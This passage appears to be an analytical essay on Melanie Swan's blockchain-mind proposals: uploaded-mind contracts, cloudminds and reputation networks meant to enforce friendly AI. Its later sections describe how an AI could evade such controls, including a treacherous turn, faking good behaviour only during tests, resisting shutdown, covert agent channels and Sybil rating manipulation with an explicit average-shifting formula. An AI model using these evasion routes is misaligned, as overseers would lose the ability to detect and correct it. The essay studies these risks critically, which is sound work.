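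Swan uses the phrase "the brain as a DAC" to mean that a mind could run like a company, with a public constitution, a budget and income from work. Its parts for input, processing and output would record one another's transactions, and ideas would serve as a currency that the system redistributes to stimulate more ideas. Smart contracts would hold the mind's goals as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Her example for a human is 0.33 Sleep + 0.33 Work + 0.33 Play.

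If Swan's formula is used to score a 24-hour day, the result is 7.92 however the person divides the hours, so 24 hours of sleep score the same as eight hours of each activity. Taking the square root of each number of hours before adding them would help, because the balanced day would then score about 2.8 and the day of sleep about 1.6. Swan calls her formula basic and would use further mathematics to describe how the parts of a life affect one another. Only that further mathematics could distinguish a good day from a bad one.

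### Memories as separate items

To build such a mind, Swan treats each memory as a discrete unit that a system can label, copy and store in several places. She sets aside the question of where human brains keep their memories. The year before, she had endorsed Bergson's view that remembering is a process and that memory has no location.

The two positions are compatible if a thinking chain is only a kind of diary, since a diary entry about school can bring back a memory without containing it. But Swan wants the mindfile eventually to live on as the person. If Bergson was right, the file would hold only the images the person recalled while the sensors were running, not the past they came from. If he was wrong, the mindfile is more plausible, but Swan loses her reason for asking how a memory returns instead of where it is.

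She still uses Bergson in the same article, where she proposes "soft-hashing" to record the felt quality of an idea that is still forming. An ordinary hash can't do this, and neither can the hashes programmers use to find near-duplicates, which give similar results for similar data. Those would show that two drafts of an idea resemble each other, but not how it felt to have the idea.

### Smart contracts as advocates

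An uploaded person would depend on whoever owned the computer they ran on. Swan proposes a smart contract, set up in advance, to act as an independent advocate. It would periodically check the conditions in which the mind runs, arrange backups in several places, and use oracles to check current standards for storage and security. She also proposes similar contracts for living people who expect to become incapacitated.

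For example, Ruth uploads her mind and rents space on a server. Her contract holds her savings and pays the host each month if an oracle reports that she is running at the agreed speed and has a recent backup. If the report is bad, the contract pays a second host to start her from the latest backup. This gives the first host a reason to look after her.

The contract can still act only on what the oracle reports. The host could secretly edit Ruth's memories, and comparing hashes wouldn't expose the edit, because her file changes with every new experience. If the first host had only paused her, the restart could leave two Ruths with one savings account. And if she later wants to stop, a contract that nobody can alter may keep restarting her. A human trustee could listen to her, but a trustee can also die or take a bribe, and Swan wants an advocate without those risks. Letting Ruth and a guardian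 change the terms together would be a compromise, but it would make the advocate somewhat less independent.

### Linking minds

In *The Future of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2016), Swan moved from single minds to linked ones. The members of a cloudmind, a group of linked minds, could be human or machine, and their shared goal might be to solve a problem or make art. People would join through continuously connected brain-computer interfaces. Swan suggests that they could adopt these in tiers of increasing complexity and risk, first for health tracking, then for information and entertainment, and finally for self-actualisation. For example, a woman might start with a sensor that warns her of seizures, use it a few years later to look things up by thought, and only then join other minds.

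One possible use is selling spare brain processing, much as volunteers lend their idle home computers to scientific projects. Brains are poorly suited to this because they are never idle in the way a computer is. A brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as during a demanding task, and it consolidates memories during sleep, so people who sold their "unused" capacity might be giving up something they need.

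Existing links between brains carry very little information. In 2019 Linxing Jiang and colleagues connected people in groups of three, so that two could tell the third whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. Each message was only a yes or no. A magnetic pulse made the third person see a flash of light for one answer and nothing for the other. The groups succeeded about 81 per cent of the time.

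Swan writes that people would need privacy, security, reversibility and retention of personal identity, among other things, to feel comfortable in a cloudmind. A blockchain might coordinate the work and assign credit for it. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralising the Self*, examine how far this could work. In their example, climate researchers connect their brains to an AI system that combines their thoughts. Each researcher has a decentralised identifier, a digital identity they control without relying on a company, and the system attaches it to their contributions. This could stop a technology company from controlling the data, but the group may also have an insight that no single member contributed.

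Dividing the credit for such an insight is hard even with perfect records. Suppose Ines and Jonas together reach a result worth 100, and neither would have reached any of it alone. Without either person, the whole 100 would be lost, so crediting each with what they added would give out 200. An equal split seems fair for two people. In a larger group, a fair split may depend on what every smaller group within it would have achieved, which records can't show because those groups never did the work.

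Privacy can also conflict with accountability. Lyreskog and colleagues imagine a network that discovers a cheap alternative to penicillin and then goes on to discover a biological weapon. If the identifiers are anonymous, nobody can find the people behind them. If the identifiers are not anonymous, investigators can see who left before the weapon appeared, but they cannot tell which of the others understood what the group was doing.

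The condition that members keep their identity conflicts with another passage in Swan's paper, which Lyreskog and colleagues quote. There she suggests that digital identities might become so easy to copy and share that it makes more sense to speak of "instances" than of distinct entities. Lyreskog and colleagues object that she leaves unclear whether this is a claim about what a person is or only about how people express themselves. If it is about what a person is, there may be no single identity to keep, and no particular person to whom the privacy or the credit belongs.

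Swan continued to write about brains and computers. Lyreskog and colleagues quote a forecast of instant access to almost all human knowledge from the 2019 paper she co-wrote on connecting brains to the cloud. *Math Agents* (2023) lists two later works she co-wrote, the book *Quantum Computing for the Brain* (2022) and a 2023 symposium paper called *Quantum Intelligence*. Their titles refer to quantum computing rather than blockchains.

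### Leaving a cloudmind

Reversibility is the hardest of Swan's conditions to meet. Tomas, a composer, spends a year linked to four other musicians. He can leave by switching off the interface, but the year has changed his brain, as any year of intense work would. He now hears harmony as the group does and expects someone else to finish his phrases, so he may be worse at composing alone than he was before. Restoring his brain would take technology far beyond the interface and would erase friendships and memories he may want to keep. Even then, his ideas would remain in the other four minds.

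Tomas has to use a mind that the group has shaped to decide whether to leave it, much as Noor had to judge her nanorobots by the values they had given her. It would help if every member regularly spent one month in six disconnected before choosing whether to return, because Tomas could then notice what he had gained and lost while the changes were still small. These breaks could not restore his original mind, and anyone who recruits him should tell him so before he joins.

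## Using reputation and blockchains to make AI behave well

Anyone who joins a cloudmind, or does business with an unfamiliar kind of mind, has to trust it. Swan thought a blockchain could help, because the two parties would need to understand only the code and not each other. In her November 2014 essay for IEET, she argued that such a network might even enforce friendly AI. Her argument has four premises:

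1. An AI needs network transactions to reach its goals, for example to gain access to resources, prove its identity and pay for things.
2. These transactions go through only if the network approves them by consensus.
3. The network approves only agents with a good reputation.
4. Only agents that behave benevolently have a good reputation.

If all four are true, an AI can reach its goals only by behaving benevolently. Suppose an AI that designs drugs wants to rent time on a laboratory's robots. The computers on the network look up its record, find that it failed to pay two other laboratories, and reject the transaction. The AI can stay pseudonymous because the network needs only its record.

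Bitcoin's computers, by contrast, accept any correctly signed payment from an account with enough coins, however badly the payer has behaved. Swan's network would need an extra rule about conduct, and she doesn't say who would write it. Two months later, in her Edge essay, she called blockchains "perhaps not a full answer" to the problem of enforcing friendly AI.

### Ways around the network

An example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro challenges the first premise. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Our future sits at the intersection of artificial intelligence and blockchain*, he described a program whose only goal is to play chess. It plays better with more computing power, so unless it has a reason not to, it will try to break into other computers and run itself there. The program would not need an approved transaction to use computing power it had stolen.

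An AI could also hire a person with a good reputation to buy things for it, or move to a network with looser rules. Even keeping agents isolated from one another is hard. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel.

Swan could strengthen the premise by putting more of the world under the network's control. If every computer, door lock and bank account checked the ledger, an AI would have few ways around the network. But Swan intends the network for humans as well as machines, so a mistaken bad rating could then lock a person out of their home and bank account.

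### Cheap identities and false ratings

Programmers have since built something close to the reputation system that Swan imagined. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed ERC-8004, a standard that would let AI agents from different organisations find and assess one another through a blockchain. One registry gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback from its clients, and a third records independent checks of its work. The identity and feedback registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon afterwards on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains.

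In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 per cent had a valid file listing at least one service. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so nobody could tell whether the reviewer had used the agent.

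The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and post the rating from there. To look for this, Xiong and colleagues traced the source of each reviewer account's first coins and flagged groups of reviewers with a common source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged ratings are removed | Median cost of posting a rating |
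|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A shared source of coins doesn't prove collusion, because strangers may get their first coins from the same place. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like software than independent customers.

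The scores are also easy to move. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts enormous numbers as ratings. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, an attacker can bring the average to any target t with one rating of (n + 1)t − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but on each blockchain the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

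These findings don't show that every reputation system would fail. The standard warns against averaging all reviewers' ratings and says other services are expected to work out better scores. But Swan's network would give people a much stronger reason to cheat. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, whereas on her network an AI's whole livelihood would depend on its score.

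As a partial remedy, *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the total that honest agents will risk on a group of accounts. If the limit is 50 dollars, a cheat who adds a thousand false accounts to the group can still draw on only 50 dollars. This caps the damage but doesn't reveal which agents mean well.

Even genuine ratings can mislead, which is a problem for the fourth premise. Clients on these registries rate things like uptime, response time and revenue. An agent that writes convincing scam emails could earn top marks from the criminals who hire it, because its victims are not its clients. A rating also belongs to an identity rather than the mind behind it, and an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer pointed out that an agent's signature doesn't cover the language model that runs it. An owner could therefore earn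 a good reputation with a careful model and then switch to a reckless one.

### When betrayal pays

Swan expected some agents to fake good behaviour, but argued that this doesn't matter because the reputation requirement and the network's incentives draw good behaviour from "malicious and bonafide alike". In *Blockchain Thinking* she compares such agents to sociopaths, who often lead productive lives. Her argument works well for everyday dealings, since a shopkeeper who is honest only for the sake of trade still gives the right change.

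Reputation is a weaker incentive when a single betrayal can bring in a great deal. A simple calculation, which is not Swan's, shows why. Suppose access to the network is worth 1 to an AI in each period, and the AI values each period at 0.9 times the one before. Its future access is then worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9. If a theft would end that access permanently, the AI would lose by stealing 5 but gain a lot by stealing 100. An AI waiting for a chance to steal 100 would behave perfectly until then, so nobody could detect the risk from its record.

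Betrayal is even more attractive if the AI can easily get a new identity. If it can return under a new name after missing three periods, it loses only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.4. A deposit makes betrayal less attractive. If the network will seize a deposit of 95 after a theft, stealing 100 costs the AI 104 and no longer pays. But honest agents would also have to deposit 95, which many newcomers couldn't afford. And no deposit would deter an AI that could take over the network, since it could keep its access and take its deposit back. Bostrom called this kind of danger a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it.

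In his answer to the 2015 Edge question, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that punishment would work on machines and asked what it would mean to fine or imprison one. His answer appears in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Swan's penalty, loss of access to the network, largely avoids Schneier's objection. It matters to any AI that still needs the network, whether or not the AI can feel shame, but it would not deter one whose only task is about to end.

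### Do machines want resources?

Swan's penalty works only on an AI that wants something from the network in the future, but she doubted that machines would share the human drive to acquire resources. An AI that didn't care about resources would have little reason to protect its reputation.

Omohundro's work could help Swan defend her first premise. Like Bostrom, he argues in his Edge answer, which MIRI also excerpts, that most systems have reason to gather resources, copy themselves and avoid being switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. If he is right, nearly every AI would have something to lose by being expelled. But it would also have reason to steal whatever it wasn't allowed to buy on the network, and to resist anyone who tried to expel it, which makes the treacherous turn more likely.

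Omohundro told O'Reilly that blockchains might prove powerful enough to regulate AI systems, and he compared this to the way people stop dealing with someone who behaves like a sociopath. He also wanted designers to choose an AI's goals very carefully. Swan's November essay doesn't discuss goals, so it leaves out the part of his plan that would still work if the network no longer deterred an AI.

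In his Edge answer, Yudkowsky shares some of Swan's hopes. He doesn't want machines to serve humans forever, and he describes a future of many strange and mostly happy minds. But he thinks that reaching it may depend on giving the first sufficiently advanced AI the right goals. Their disagreement is partly about how power will be distributed among AIs. Reputation can restrain AIs of similar strength that develop side by side, because each will need the others, but an AI that gets far ahead may not need anyone's approval.

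AI companies put humans in charge. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within limits the company sets. Swan, by contrast, would treat all entities equally, so on a network made up mostly of AIs, the AIs could give a machine a bad rating for obeying its owner. She could avoid this by separating moral standing from authority, as we do with children, whose pain matters as much as an adult's but who aren't allowed to drive.

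### "Code is law"

*Blockchain Thinking* gives three further reasons to expect blockchains to produce friendly AI. Machines can read and execute code, and anyone can inspect the public record to see what an AI is doing. The third reason is that the AI won't change its behaviour later, because "code is law" and nobody can modify the code once it is running. Swan also suggests using a blockchain as a sandbox, where developers could test artificial minds with many combinations of abilities and ethical settings.

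These advantages apply more to smart contracts than to AIs. A programmer can read a short contract and work out what it will do. The leading AI models are neural networks with billions of learned numbers, and even if all of them were published, a reader couldn't work out from them whether the model will lie. Similarly, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan wrote in the Edge collection that programmers understand each step a machine takes but not the behaviour that billions of steps produce. Testing an AI in a sandbox would catch some faults, but an AI that realised it was being tested could behave well only during the test.

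Permanent code also makes mistakes permanent. Swan wants smart contracts to hold an AI's goals, but her formula for balancing sleep, work and play shows how easily a goal can go wrong. It gives every division of the day the same score. She also suggests deriving the weights from the time a person spends on each activity, as recorded by a phone. If a program then multiplied those shares by the hours, a balanced day with eight hours of each activity would score 8, and a day spent entirely asleep would score 24. The formula is only a sketch, but even a much better one could contain an error that nobody noticed until the contract was running.

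Stuart Russell, another contributor to the Edge collection, objected to treating an AI's goals as fixed from outside, since people expect one another to learn what is desirable. An AI that learned this way would need goals that can change, which an unalterable contract rules out.

Swan had recognized part of the problem in the Edge essay, where she wrote that code keeps running after conditions change. The best-known test came in the spring of 2016, about six months after *Blockchain Thinking* first appeared in print. Thousands of people put about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. The fund's code paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program to repeat the same withdrawal before the balance changed, and moved about 3.6 million ether into a separate contract,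 where the fund's rules locked it for several weeks.

The code had run exactly as written. If code were law, the attacker would have owned the money, as someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter. Most of the Ethereum community disagreed, and in July they adopted software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the original ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic.

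The rescue contradicts Swan's claim that nobody can modify running code. It is still encouraging for safety, because people could correct a serious mistake. They succeeded partly because the lock gave them weeks to argue, whereas an AI that could spend the money within minutes would leave them no time. A majority that can take money back from a thief can also abuse that power by rewriting an AI's rules for its own benefit.

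### Ledgers and regulators

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) presents a much more detailed plan than Swan's. Its eleven rules would, among other things, store an AI's ethics on a ledger where nobody can alter them, give the AI's important parts identity codes, keep an audit trail of how it uses those parts, and deny society's resources to offenders. Identity codes would help engineers find a faulty part and shut it down, which a bad reputation alone cannot do.

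Carlson defines morality as the absence of force and fraud, so every voluntary exchange is moral. He admits that this may not protect people from an AI that is extremely good at persuasion. The rules also don't seem to handle a single AI with overwhelming power. Carlson responds that each generation of AI would bind the next by contract, but that depends on the first generation having good values. A ledger can also preserve a statement of values without making an AI follow it. Carlson would place the values at the root of the AI's control system, but concedes that this may take a lot of development.

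Carlson prefers licences granted through private markets to licences from the state, arguing that scattered private authorities are harder to corrupt or hack. This is nearly the opposite of IEET's technoprogressive position, which calls for democratic regulation. If a public regulator wrongly blocked an AI that reads a hospital's X-rays, the hospital could appeal, and voters could replace the politicians responsible. With a blockchain network, the hospital would instead have to persuade the people who run the network's computers, who have no duty to its patients. When Ethereum's users voted on the DAO rescue, their votes were weighted by how much ether they held.

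Swan later moved towards regulation. In *Smart Network Field Theory*, Swan and dos Santos (2018) suggested a "Deep Thinkers Registry" for advanced AI systems, whose licences might be renewed only after a yearly review by an ethics board. Five years later, *Math Agents*, which Swan wrote with three colleagues, said any AI project must consider alignment. It described the current solution as training with human feedback and human checks on AI output. It also endorsed efforts to set up global AI regulators.

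*Math Agents* still proposes using blockchains to register AIs, with verified identities and clear liability. A body modelled on the American securities industry's self-regulator would oversee annual audits. Registered AIs would pay their fees in a token that expires every year, so that none could gain economic power by hoarding it. This is a sensible precaution against the drive for resources that Omohundro described, although an AI could still hoard ordinary money.

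The change from pseudonyms to verified identities matters for an AI that advises people. *AI Health Agents* (Swan, Kido and colleagues, 2024) proposes a personal health adviser that would continuously monitor smartwatch data. If a pseudonymous adviser with an excellent reputation told a patient to ignore a heart attack, the network could refuse its next transaction, but the patient's family would have nobody to sue. If the adviser were registered, they would at least know who was responsible.
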